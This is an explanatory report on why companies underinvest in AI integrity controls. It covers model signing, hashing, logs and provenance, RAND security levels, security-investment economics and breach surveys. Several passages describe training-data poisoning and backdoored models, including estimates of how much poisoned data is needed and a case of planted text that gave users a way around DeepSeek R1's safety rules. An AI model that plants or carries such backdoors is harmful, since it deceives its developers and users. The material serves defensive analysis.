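# Why companies underinvest in AI integrity controls: speed to market, skills shortages and legacy systems

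## What AI integrity controls are, and what counts as spending too little

AI integrity controls are measures that protect an AI model, its training data, its instructions and the machines that run it from secret or unauthorised change. Some are as simple as a fingerprint of a file. Others, such as a reliable test for hidden behaviour in a finished model, do not exist yet. Security writers often hold that companies spend less on these controls than the risk warrants. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an August 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier with Davi Ottenheimer, briefly gives three reasons, without figures: companies put speed to market first, development teams may lack the specialist knowledge, and teams struggle to add the controls to legacy systems (older software designed without them). Whether those reasons hold up depends a good deal on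 which controls companies could actually buy and how "too little" is measured.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, and a thief can break it by copying a model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training. Availability means keeping a system running, and an attacker can break it by flooding an AI data centre with traffic until the service stops. Integrity means keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted. An attacker can break it by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. For example, a backdoored coding model might write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the file.

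*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines AI integrity as the absence of "secret or unauthorized modifications" that might corrupt what a system produces or how it acts. The definition covers unauthorised changes made by an intruder. It also covers a chief executive who quietly has a model trained to favour the executive's own interests, even if the company has given the executive full authority, because the change is secret.

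In their account, market forces protect availability, because an outage costs revenue the same day, and confidentiality gets growing attention, but integrity comes last. The published frameworks mostly support this. The best-known one, from the American research organisation RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), covers only theft and copying and puts integrity outside its scope. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same scheme to keeping research secrets confidential. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

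*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. This draft, from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from the leading AI companies, lists integrity beside the other two aims and sets rules for screening training data. None of these works compares budgets, so "least attention" is a fair description of the frameworks but only a guess about spending.

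### How the controls work

The basic tool is the hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Change one bit of the file and the string comes out different. Signing builds on it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format that Google, NVIDIA and others worked out for AI models:

1. The publisher hashes every file that belongs to the model: weights, configuration, and so on.
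2. The publisher puts the hashes into one list.
3. A program signs the list with the publisher's private key, which nobody else holds.
4. Anyone who receives the model hashes the files again and checks the list and signature with the matching public key. A mismatch means that somebody altered a file or that the model came from somebody else.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool that signs or verifies a model with a single command.

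A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a model that already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it will still pass the check. Someone also has to run the check. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but enforcing those signatures when a company downloads a model to serve it remains manual. Signing can also be too slow, at least for the largest models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that signing on ordinary processors slows in proportion to model size, which makes it impractical to repeat at every stage of a model's life, and proposes moving the work to the graphics chips that run the model.

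Many users download a quantized copy of a model, which a third party has compressed to fit smaller machines. The original developer's signature does not cover that copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 198 eligible repositories among the 200 most downloaded in one popular compressed format. None recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the compressed file from its source and get the same bytes. The format has no field for the build environment, which partly explains the result. But in a trial on four of the repositories, seven of eight files came out identical on standard processors once Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the publishers had left out. So for recent files, a good part of the gap is missing documentation, which is cheap to fix.

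Signing protects a model on its way to the machine that will run it, but a model in use needs a separate check. An attacker with access to the serving machines could replace the approved weights with a poisoned version, and careful control of the training data would not prevent this. Companies can detect the change by hashing the weights on those machines at intervals and comparing the result with the hash of the approved version. Banerjee and Aarne would like the comparison to run through a channel that hardware enforces, since an intruder who can swap the weights might also be able to alter the program that checks them. The same comparison works for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts ahead of every user's message. It does not work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare against. Saving a full record of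 each step takes a lot of storage.

Two-person approval stops a single employee from putting a change into use alone. NIST, the American standards institute, calls this old and general rule dual authorisation. In text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, it advises organisations to consider rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Their draft adds cryptographic enforcement, which splits the secret between two people so that neither can act without the other. Banerjee and Aarne want the rule to cover the release of a model, any edit to a training dataset and any update to the filters that clean the data. At least one frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) already has a form of it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls, though the stated purpose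 is to protect the weights from theft. The rule is weakest at the top of a company, where senior people can often override security controls.

Logs record who did what. A tamper-resistant log is one that an intruder, or an administrator with something to hide, cannot rewrite, for example because it is stored on drives that allow entries to be added but never changed. Making a log public is another way to protect it. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore ties each signature to a verified identity and records both in a log that verifiers check, so a forged signature would have to appear there. For a model release, Banerjee and Aarne would log who approved it, what tests it went through and how the model is meant to behave. A log prevents nothing by itself and is useful after something has gone wrong, so it is easy to put off.

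Provenance records extend the same idea to data. The developer stores the address and time of collection for text from the web, and the name of the source model for text that another model wrote. Recording the source model matters because a model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait, as researchers at Anthropic found. A "teacher" model prompted to prefer owls generated only sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appears only when both models start from the same base model, as happens when a company trains on its own model's output.

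Audits look for tampering that got past everything else, but current techniques can't reliably find it. Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much poisoned data an attacker would need. They start from an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, roughly 287,000 tokens (word fragments), planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They then consider a much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison. The attacker would need to get about 287 million tokens into the raw data, which is only 0.00029% of the total but still some 250,000 documents. The calculation assumes that the 250-document result carries over to a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment. Still, that volume is within reach of an intelligence service, and more sophisticated poisoning doesn't need as much data. In one attack, an AI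 judge that knew exactly how the poisoning worked still failed to pick out the bad samples.

Auditing the finished model is no easier. Testers who only query a model are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger. Examining the weights can often reveal what querying misses, but attackers can design backdoors to evade that too. Banerjee, writing separately, suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could expose both the backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and it works only if nobody has tampered with the stored dataset since training.

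### What a company can buy

The essay on Schneier on Security ends by saying that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist, while Banerjee and Aarne call every approach to the problem significantly underdeveloped. These claims are mostly about different controls. Hashing, signing, two-person approval, write-once logs and records of where data came from are established engineering, though they present some difficulties at the scale of the largest models. Reliably detecting disguised poisoned data, proving that a finished model holds no backdoor, and verifying a training run while it is under way are unsolved research problems. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen all outside data, but they say in the same draft that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

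Nobody can buy a control that does not exist, so its absence from a company's budget is not evidence of haste or a lack of staff, though it may reflect research funding. It is fairer to judge underspending by established controls, but Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these slow researchers down enough to put companies off. Developers routinely save checkpoints and record how well the model performs at each, which is enough to expose crude tampering with the weights. Failing to check these records would be harder to excuse, and Banerjee "wouldn't be surprised" if companies move so fast that they never look.

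### Who can control what

The team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it, according to the OpenSSF, the software-security foundation behind the signing format. The controls a company could reasonably spend money on depend on its role in that process.

Frontier developers hold the weights, the training pipeline and the serving machines, so they can run every control above. They are vulnerable through the public web, where anyone can publish poisoned text for a crawler to collect. The later stages of training are less exposed because they use mostly private data, which an attacker needs inside access to alter.

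A firm that builds products on a downloaded model can verify the model's signature, hash the copy it serves and guard any data it uses to adapt the model. A firm that rents a model over the internet can protect its own prompts, data and code, but must trust the provider for the rest. Sharif states in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a particular model version. A firm renting a model therefore cannot confirm which weights produced an answer.

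Firms that only use AI products have even less control. They can choose suppliers, write integrity terms into contracts and limit what the AI may do without human review. They can also buy from several developers and have one model check another's work, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest for governments. A hospital or bank in this position is not underinvesting if it spends nothing on model signing.

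### RAND's security levels

Much of the debate about frontier developers uses a scale from RAND, which ranks security by the attacker it can likely stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic efforts by professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. SL5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which may involve a thousand people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most of them were just finishing SL2. The levels concern theft of weights, but some of the listed measures, such as approval by several people and regular comparison with a known-good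 system, also protect integrity. Banerjee and Aarne propose adding integrity requirements at SL3 to SL5.

### What "too little" means

A company underinvests when one more dollar spent on controls would save more than a dollar of expected losses, counting losses to everyone. RAND's security levels relate security measures to attackers but leave out what an attack would cost, and RAND says explicitly that they don't settle how much security anyone needs. Being at SL3 therefore doesn't by itself mean that a company is spending too little.

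Whether a company spends too little depends on whose losses are counted. In an invented example, a control costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of releasing a tampered model from 3% to 1%. Such a release would cost the company $40 million and everybody else $400 million. The control saves the company an expected $0.8 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the company is right to refuse it on its own accounts. Counting everyone's losses, the control saves $8.8 million a year, so the company is underinvesting even though it has made no error. Economists call the losses that fall on outsiders an externality, and have formal models of the company's own calculation.

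If the company's own loss were $150 million instead, the control would save it $3 million and cost $2 million. A company that still refused would be spending less than is best for itself, perhaps because its managers had misjudged the odds. Better information might correct that, but it would not help in the $40 million case, where the decision would change only if a rule or liability made the company bear the outside losses.

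In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo thinks outsiders bear most of the losses in the case of frontier developers. If a foreign state plants backdoors to use in a war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Banerjee and Aarne's ranking of attackers is consistent with this. They consider states the most likely attackers and ordinary criminals much less likely, because tampering pays criminals poorly compared with theft or ransom. But the developer also risks its reputation, and if it found poisoning that it could not train away, it might have to restart a training run, which Banerjee and Aarne call financially catastrophic.

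Under this definition, skills shortages and legacy systems do not by themselves show that a company spends too little. They make controls more expensive, which lowers the best level of spending for society as well as for the company. A company that declines a ruinously expensive rebuild of a twenty-year-old system may be spending the right amount. Pressure to reach the market quickly is different, because competitors pick up many of the sales a company loses through delay, so the loss is much larger for the company than for society. Nevo makes the related point that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security when its competitors do not. Competition can therefore lead a company to spend less than is best for society, even where controls are cheap and it has the staff to run them.

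Nobody has measured the expected loss from AI tampering precisely, and the most successful tampering goes unnoticed. Most evidence on underinvestment therefore uses a substitute benchmark, such as a security level, a list of recommended practices or what managers say they ought to be doing. These benchmarks can show that a control is missing, but showing that a company spends too little also requires an argument about who would have borne the loss.

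## Economic models of why companies spend too little

The company in the $40 million example could only buy the control or refuse it. Most security budgeting is a decision about how much to spend, and each extra dollar usually buys less protection than the one before. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model of that decision. The company in the model knows its risks, can hire whoever it needs and never miscalculates. If even that company spends too little, ignorance and a lack of staff can't fully explain underinvestment.

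### The Gordon–Loeb model

The company has something to protect, such as a customer list or a set of model weights. An attack comes with probability t. If the company has added no new security, the attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the company λ dollars. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company can lower v but can't change t, so they multiply t by λ to get the potential loss, L. With no new spending, the expected loss is vL.

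Now let the company spend z dollars on security, and write S(z, v) for the chance that an attack succeeds after that. Gordon and Loeb require that S equal v when the company spends nothing, that each further dollar lower it by less than the last, and that no finite budget bring it to zero. One simple formula that fits is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. The company's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids, minus what it spent:

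[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. When β = 1, that point is

z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

or zero, if vαL is 1 or less.

Suppose an attack is certain and has an even chance of success, so v = 0.5. Let the loss L be $10 million and α be one per million dollars, which means the first million spent halves the attacker's chances. The expected loss is $5 million. The formula gives √5 − 1, so the best budget is about $1.24 million. Spending that much lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50% to about 22% and cuts the expected loss by $2.76 million, which leaves the company $1.53 million ahead after paying for the controls. The company is right to accept the remaining expected loss of $2.24 million, because preventing more of it would cost more than it saved.

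The budget in this example is about a quarter of the expected loss, vL. When β = 1, the optimal budget never exceeds 25% of vL, whatever the other numbers. The general ceiling is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is about 30% when β = 2 and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. A company that spends a third of its expected loss on security may therefore already be spending too much. Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for this family of formulas and for a second one, S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), but left open whether it holds for every formula that meets their conditions.

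In the second family, the best budget falls back to zero for very vulnerable assets because they become too expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and an α of 0.00001 per dollar, spending pays only if the vulnerability lies between roughly 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to keep the sale of a business unit secret when too many people already know. Text collected from the public web may be somewhat similar, because screening works poorly against sophisticated attackers. If so, a developer might do better to spend little on screening web text and more on guarding the private data used in later stages of training.

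The Gordon-Loeb model treats investment as a single decision at one moment, so it leaves out any advantage from being first to market. It also assumes that companies can increase spending smoothly, with no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb say they didn't intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses, which rules out cases such as a backdoored coding model that much of the government uses. They also acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for finding t, v or λ. For tampering with AI models, these inputs are mostly guesses, so the 37% figure is more useful as a check on intuition than as a rule for setting budgets.

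### Adding the losses of outsiders

Gordon and Loeb count only the company's own losses. Suppose a successful attack would also cost customers and other outsiders $30 million. The total potential loss is then $40 million, and the best amount to spend is √20 − 1, or about $3.47 million.

| | Company's own losses | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Potential loss | $10m | $40m |
| Expected loss with no spending | $5m | $20m |
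| Best spend | $1.24m | $3.47m |
| Chance that the attack succeeds at that spend | 22% | 11% |
| Net benefit of that spend | $1.53m | $12.06m |

Once the company has spent $1.24 million on security, another dollar would reduce its own expected losses by one dollar and total expected losses across society, including its own, by four dollars. The company stops there, although spending another $2.24 million would reduce expected losses across society by $4.47 million.

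The 37% ceiling can mislead in this situation. The $3.47 million budget is 17% of everyone's expected loss but 69% of the company's own, so a security chief who applied the ceiling to the company's losses alone would reject the budget that is best for everyone.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) links this effect to "rational underinvestment" by private companies. *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, cites the economist Hal Varian's example of computer owners who might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. An AI developer could face a similar choice. If a backdoored coding model writes insecure code into customers' products, the customers suffer the break-ins,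 perhaps years later, and few victims will trace them back to the model.

The size of the gap depends entirely on the $30 million figure, which is invented. If outsiders stood to lose only $2 million, the best budget for everyone would be $1.45 million, and the company's own budget would be close to that. It is easy to believe that outside losses far exceed the company's own when a frontier developer's models write code for banks and governments, but much harder to believe for a retailer whose chatbot recommends shoes.

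### What a delay does to the calculation

The analysis so far counts only the money spent on security, but many integrity controls also slow people down. Suppose a control delays a product by four weeks, and each week of delay costs the company $1.5 million. The delay costs $6 million, which is more than the company's whole expected loss of $5 million, so the control would be a bad purchase even if it made tampering impossible. For everyone affected, taken together, the delay is worth accepting if the control removes at least 30% of their combined expected loss of $20 million.

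A delay acts as a fixed cost, because the company bears all of it before any security spending does any good. Gordon and Loeb note that a large enough fixed cost reduces the best budget to zero. In the example, the company's best budget leaves it $1.53 million ahead, so it would accept a delay of just over a week. The best budget for society is worth $12.06 million, which would justify a delay of eight weeks. The company will therefore skip any control that delays the product by between about one and eight weeks, even though society would want it.

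The 30% figure is based on treating the company's $6 million loss as the whole social cost of the delay, but the true cost could be lower or higher. If rivals picked up half of the lost sales, society would lose only $3 million, and the control would need to remove only 15% of the expected loss. But customers also lose when a useful product arrives late, and their loss may exceed what they would have paid for it. If the product saves lives, their loss could be much greater.

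### Releasing early and patching later

Anderson argues that software markets tend to end up with one dominant company because a product gains value as more people use it, extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and customers find it expensive to switch. Arriving early can decide which company wins, so a week's delay can cost much more than a week's sales. Anderson concludes that the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is often perfectly rational. Security can also get in the way of the outside developers whose applications draw users to a platform, which gives a young platform another reason to leave it out.

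*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, adds a later stage. Once a platform has captured its market, its owner tends to add too much security, because security features help to lock customers in. If AI follows the same path, underinvestment would be worst while companies are still competing for position and would partly correct itself afterwards, though the added controls may be those that suit the owner. It is unclear whether AI will follow this path, because a company that rents a model through a standard interface can often change supplier easily, which makes an early lead worth less than it was for an operating system.

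*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models the second half of Anderson's slogan, getting it right later. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers will install it. A $1 million patch costs $100 per customer for a product with 10,000 users and 10 cents per customer for one with 10 million. A vendor who expects a large market therefore has good reason to release a buggier product early and fix it afterwards.

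In the model in *Sell First, Fix Later*, releasing software early and patching it later isn't necessarily bad for customers. A monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because users would rather have the imperfect product sooner. When two companies compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, but invests more in patches. The 2006 journal version of the paper keeps the central result about early release. An early release is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a company is underinvesting.

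The argument for releasing early and patching later assumes that patches work, but integrity failures seem harder to patch than ordinary bugs. Vendors usually learn about bugs from customer complaints, but nobody complains about a well-made backdoor until someone uses it. Once a developer finds one, it may have to restart the training run, which costs far more than a software patch. If the developer published the weights for download, it also cannot repair the copies on other people's machines. Early release makes sense for flaws that a company can fix cheaply later, such as a missing log or an unsigned file. It makes much less sense when nobody has screened the training set, because the effects of that data are built into the weights.

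### Races between developers

Competition creates a further problem. Suppose two developers each face the figures from the worked example, where the control is worth $1.53 million and delays a release by four weeks. If both delay, customers wait and neither loses sales. If only one delays, it loses $6 million, of which its rival gains $5 million.

Each developer is better off skipping the control, whatever its rival does. If the rival adopts it, skipping brings in $5 million, while adopting brings in $1.53 million. If the rival skips it, skipping brings in nothing, while adopting loses $4.47 million. Both therefore skip, and each ends up $1.53 million worse off than if both had adopted the control.

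The race example differs from the problem of outside losses in a way that matters for policy. The two developers would both gain, by their own accounts, from a rule that bound them equally, so they have a reason to ask for one, whereas a company whose security mainly protects outsiders would gain nothing from such a rule and has a reason to resist it. A developer that publicly supports a common security standard but declines to go first is behaving as the race example predicts, though it may also be seeking publicity.

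*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how much caution to give up for speed. A team's score is its skill minus its caution, the highest score wins, and the winner's caution determines the chance of disaster. Adding teams can make disaster more likely, and so can greater hostility between them, particularly when reducing caution affects a team's score more than skill does. Information can also increase the risk. Two teams that know they are closely matched in skill each have reason to cut their caution to almost nothing, while a team that doesn't know its rivals' skill may keep more of it.

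The paper is about safety precautions in general, and the disaster it models hurts the teams along with everyone else, which gives each team some reason for restraint. Tampering that mainly harms outsiders gives a developer less reason to hold back, so the race could be worse for integrity controls than in the model. But a developer that comes second in a commercial AI race still has a business, which weakens the pressure to cut precautions.

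### Buyers cannot see integrity

Some of the losses outside the company fall on its own customers, who could in principle pay for protection. Anderson explains why they don't with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. A town has 100 good cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. A buyer who expects even odds of getting a good car will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars are sold, and once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000.

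Anderson and Moore argue that software buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones, so they won't pay more for security, and vendors have little reason to provide it. AI integrity is especially hard for buyers to see. Two coding models may score the same on every benchmark even though one developer checked its training data and kept records and the other did neither.

Suppose that customers bear $20 million of the $30 million in outside losses in the earlier example. If they could see the company's controls, and the price they paid fully reflected those controls, the company would act as though $30 million were at stake instead of $10 million. Its best budget would rise from $1.24 million to about $2.87 million, with no change in the law. The remaining gap, up to $3.47 million, comes from losses to people who buy nothing from the company and so can't reward it for better controls.

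One objection, made in the 2010 Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, is that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers. The post cites research that Microsoft and RSA commissioned from the analysts Forrester, in which nearly every company rated its own controls as equally effective, though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Anderson and Moore partly concede the point, writing that in many cases even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is.

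Each side seems right about some controls. A developer knows whether it signs its models, whether one employee can release a model alone and whether anybody looks at the logs. The used-car story fits these controls well, and honest disclosure would give buyers useful information. But no developer can yet be sure that its finished model is free of backdoors, so disclosure can't give buyers that assurance. On backdoors, better research would help buyers more than more open sellers would.

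Independent certification is the usual remedy when buyers can't judge a product's quality, but it has a bad record in security. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products, the vendor pays the laboratory that does the evaluation. Anderson points out that vendors therefore look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions, and reports that the scheme proved unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. Insurance might also help, because insurers have to find out which clients are careless. But a flaw in a widely used system can hit many policyholders at once, which Anderson and Moore give as one reason insurers found such risks unattractive. A tampered model from a popular developer could likewise affect many policyholders at once.

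The value of a control also depends on what others do. Anderson and Moore compare security to a medieval city wall where each family guards one stretch, so the laziest family determines how safe everyone is in a siege. A company that checks every file it downloads can still get poisoned data from a supplier that checks nothing, which lowers the return on the company's own checks. Similarly, a publisher gains little by signing its models if few users verify the signatures, and users gain little by setting up verification if few publishers sign. Anderson and Moore observe that a technology may never spread if everyone waits for others to go first. Two older security protocols, SSH and IPsec, avoided this problem because they were useful inside a single company from the start. Model signing might too, since a large developer can use it to check that the model on its servers is the one its training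 team approved.

### AI capability that outruns control

In the models above, a company faces a risk and decides how much to spend against it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets the company affect the risk as well, through its decision about how widely to deploy AI. The company's profit is

(θ + μ)D − D²/2 − [D/(D + d)] × λDθ − d

where D is how widely the company deploys AI and d is what it spends on defending those systems. The capability of the AI is θ, and μ is how ready the company's workflows are to benefit from it. In Choi's model λ measures how much damage a successful attack can do, given the limits that the company has placed on what each system can reach. The first two terms are the productivity gain, less the growing cost of reorganising work. The fraction D/(D + d) is the chance of a breach, and λDθ is the damage if it happens.

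The crucial assumption is that damage grows with capability. Choi argues that companies give more capable AI more access to data and more freedom to act before they have built controls that could contain it. Choi calls this mismatch the governance-capability gap and applies the model only to companies that have it. No existing dataset records whether companies actually give AI more authority as it becomes more capable. If a company can deploy a better model without giving it more access, the main result disappears.

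For a given level of deployment, the best defence budget is D(√(λθ) − 1), or zero if λθ is 1 or less. The company then chooses D. Once defence is worth paying for, the best choice is

D = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

An increase in capability raises both the first term and the security burden in the last one. If λ is above 1, the burden grows faster until θ reaches λ, after which the productivity gain grows faster. Until that point, better AI leads the company to deploy less, which Choi calls the deployment paradox. In a numerical illustration for healthcare, where λ = 2 and μ = 2, the best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then climbs to 1.68 when capability reaches 5. The units are arbitrary. Choi set λ by comparing average breach costs across industries, so the numbers show the shape of the curve but don't describe actual hospitals.

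A sensible company in this model may even turn down a better AI system. In the illustration, the retail and industrial companies upgrade from a capability of 0.5 to 2, while the financial and healthcare companies keep the old system. This does not fit easily with the idea that companies deploy AI in a hurry. If they do rush ahead with thin controls, as many managers say in surveys, perhaps they misjudge the danger, outsiders bear most of it, or they fear rivals. Choi leaves rivalry out of the model but notes that competition might push companies to adopt systems they would otherwise refuse.

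Choi does include outside losses, and counting them can lower the ideal defence budget. Take the financial company, with λ = 1.25 and θ = 2, and suppose that outsiders lose as much as the company does. Left alone, the company deploys 1.84 units of AI and spends 0.58 on defence for each one. By Choi's formulas, the best outcome for society is 0.53 units with 1.24 of defence for each, which lowers total defence spending from 1.07 to 0.65. From society's point of view, the company deploys too much AI for the protection it has, but someone who looked only at the size of its security budget would conclude that it was spending too much.

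The model covers breaches in general, but one lesson applies well to integrity. Choi separates day-to-day security spending, which makes a breach less likely, from the slow work of limiting what each system can access, which makes a breach less harmful. Those limits would also reduce the damage from a backdoored model. A company can restrict a model's access to its payment system without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, which is useful as long as no reliable test exists. Choi's analysis also suggests why companies put this work off. Redesigning access inside an old organisation gets steeply more expensive the further it goes, so even a forward-looking company may rationally leave some of the work undone, which Choi calls "rational security debt".

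### The case for spending little

A company that spends almost nothing on integrity may have calculated its best budget correctly. The worked example assumed that an attack was certain. If the chance of an attack is instead below 20%, the company's best budget is zero, because even the first dollar it spends saves it less than a dollar. Below 5%, the best budget is zero even when outsiders' losses are counted. Between 5% and 20%, some spending would be best for society, though often not much. At 10%, the best budget for society is about $410,000.

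Most companies may well be in that region. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, understaff security and patch late. They argue that these companies have made a seemingly rational bet. Skilled attackers were scarce, because many people with the skills could earn a good living legally and the police caught some of the rest. There were far more vulnerable companies than attackers could target, so an obscure firm could neglect its defences for years without suffering any harm.

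Criminals have even less reason to tamper with AI than to do ordinary hacking. States have other motives for tampering, but few companies interest them. At current levels of AI capability, Banerjee and Aarne think even states are unlikely to attempt sabotage (making a model perform worse), though they expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons.

Companies have even more reason to spend little when controls are weak. In the example, if a million dollars bought a fifth as much protection or less (α of 0.2 or below), the company should spend nothing even though an attack was certain. Screening for disguised poisoned data may be about that weak against a skilled attacker. Waiting for better tools is then reasonable, provided that somebody is funding their development. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead to that funding.

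This reasoning makes a persuasive case for low spending at the shoe retailer, but a much weaker one at a frontier developer. States with a motive to tamper are interested in the developer's models, and its products would carry the damage to millions of others. Low profits also make criminal attacks rarer but no less harmful. Murphy and Stone report that WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked files and demanded payment, caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000.

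The bet is also getting worse. Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower the cost of each attack, let less skilled people launch one, and make attackers harder to identify. Choi cites an early case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a manipulated version of the company's own coding agent automated major stages of the attacks. Individuals can also tamper with models without state backing. Banerjee and Aarne describe how one security researcher, acting alone, planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which gave users a way around its safety rules.

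Some evidence suggests that companies weigh the risk of an attack less carefully than this account implies. Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to raise security spending sharply after an attack. A company that had correctly estimated a 2% annual chance of an attack would have little reason to double its budget just because one happened. It could argue that it had learned something new, such as that attackers now know its name, but Murphy and Stone think that even before AI, many companies were simply wrong about the odds or the damage. This mistake is easy to make with model tampering, because a model with an undiscovered backdoor looks the same to the company as a clean one.

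### Low spending at a well-informed, well-staffed company

A company that had no such illusions and employed every specialist it wanted would still stop at $1.24 million if outsiders bore most of the loss. It would still skip a four-week delay, fear going first in a race, and find that customers won't pay for a quality they can't see. It would also still have an incentive to release early and patch later, though in that case customers may be getting what they want. Better information and more staff would help with misjudged odds and with controls bought without knowing whether they worked. They would do little about the other problems unless a law or a contract moved some of the outside losses back onto the company.

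In the Gordon–Loeb model, a skills shortage lowers α, because inexperienced staff get less protection out of each dollar. Halving α in the example reduces the company's best budget only slightly, from $1.24 million to $1.16 million, but raises the attacker's chance of success from 22% to 32%. The best budget for everyone rises from $3.47 million to $4.32 million. So a shortage can do real damage while barely changing the company's budget. Incentives can have a similar effect. Anderson and Moore report that British banks, which could usually blame customers for cash-machine fraud, spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud.

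A legacy system adds a fixed cost, much as a delay does. In the example, the company will pay up to $1.53 million to retrofit an old system for the control, while everyone together would gain from paying up to $12.06 million. If the retrofit costs $5 million, the company will refuse. A manager could truthfully blame the old system, but the company would have paid for the retrofit if it bore everyone's losses.

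## What companies report about haste and missing controls

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, companies usually report that they adopted AI faster than they could secure it. The surveys count missing controls reasonably well, but they are much weaker on why the controls are missing, since a manager who blames an old system may be telling the truth and still leave out the main reason. Few of the survey questions are about integrity.

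### Access controls at breached companies

The most quoted figures come from an annual study of data breaches that IBM sponsors. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries it out by interviewing people at organisations that recently had a breach. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of 600 organisations reported a security incident on an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use or change a system. The next study covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that roughly one in five had an AI-related breach, and that 92% of these lacked proper access controls.

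Neither percentage means much without the rate among companies whose AI nobody breached. IBM doesn't give that rate, but it does report that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the study by a legal-technology publication, the 40% covers all the breached organisations, and the exact share with an AI-related breach is 21%. Those figures are enough for an estimate:

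| | Used access controls on AI | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related breach | 10 | 116 | 126 |
| Other breaches only | 231 | 245 | 476 |
| All | 241 | 361 | 602 |

About 51% of the organisations with only other kinds of breach lacked access controls, compared with 92% of those with an AI-related breach. Going without these controls was therefore common even where nobody had broken into the AI.

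The estimate assumes that IBM's two questions measured the same thing, and they may not have. Someone whose AI system has just been broken into will find it hard to call its access controls "proper", whereas the 40% seems to count any company that used some. That would exaggerate the difference. Companies with no AI would reduce the difference, because they would count as lacking controls they didn't need.

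The bigger problem is that the study included only organisations that had a breach. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a company needs to know how likely an attack is before it can decide what to spend, and interviews with victims can't show that. Thousands of companies may have run AI without access controls over the same period and lost nothing, in which case the bet that Murphy and Stone describe succeeded for them, at least that year.

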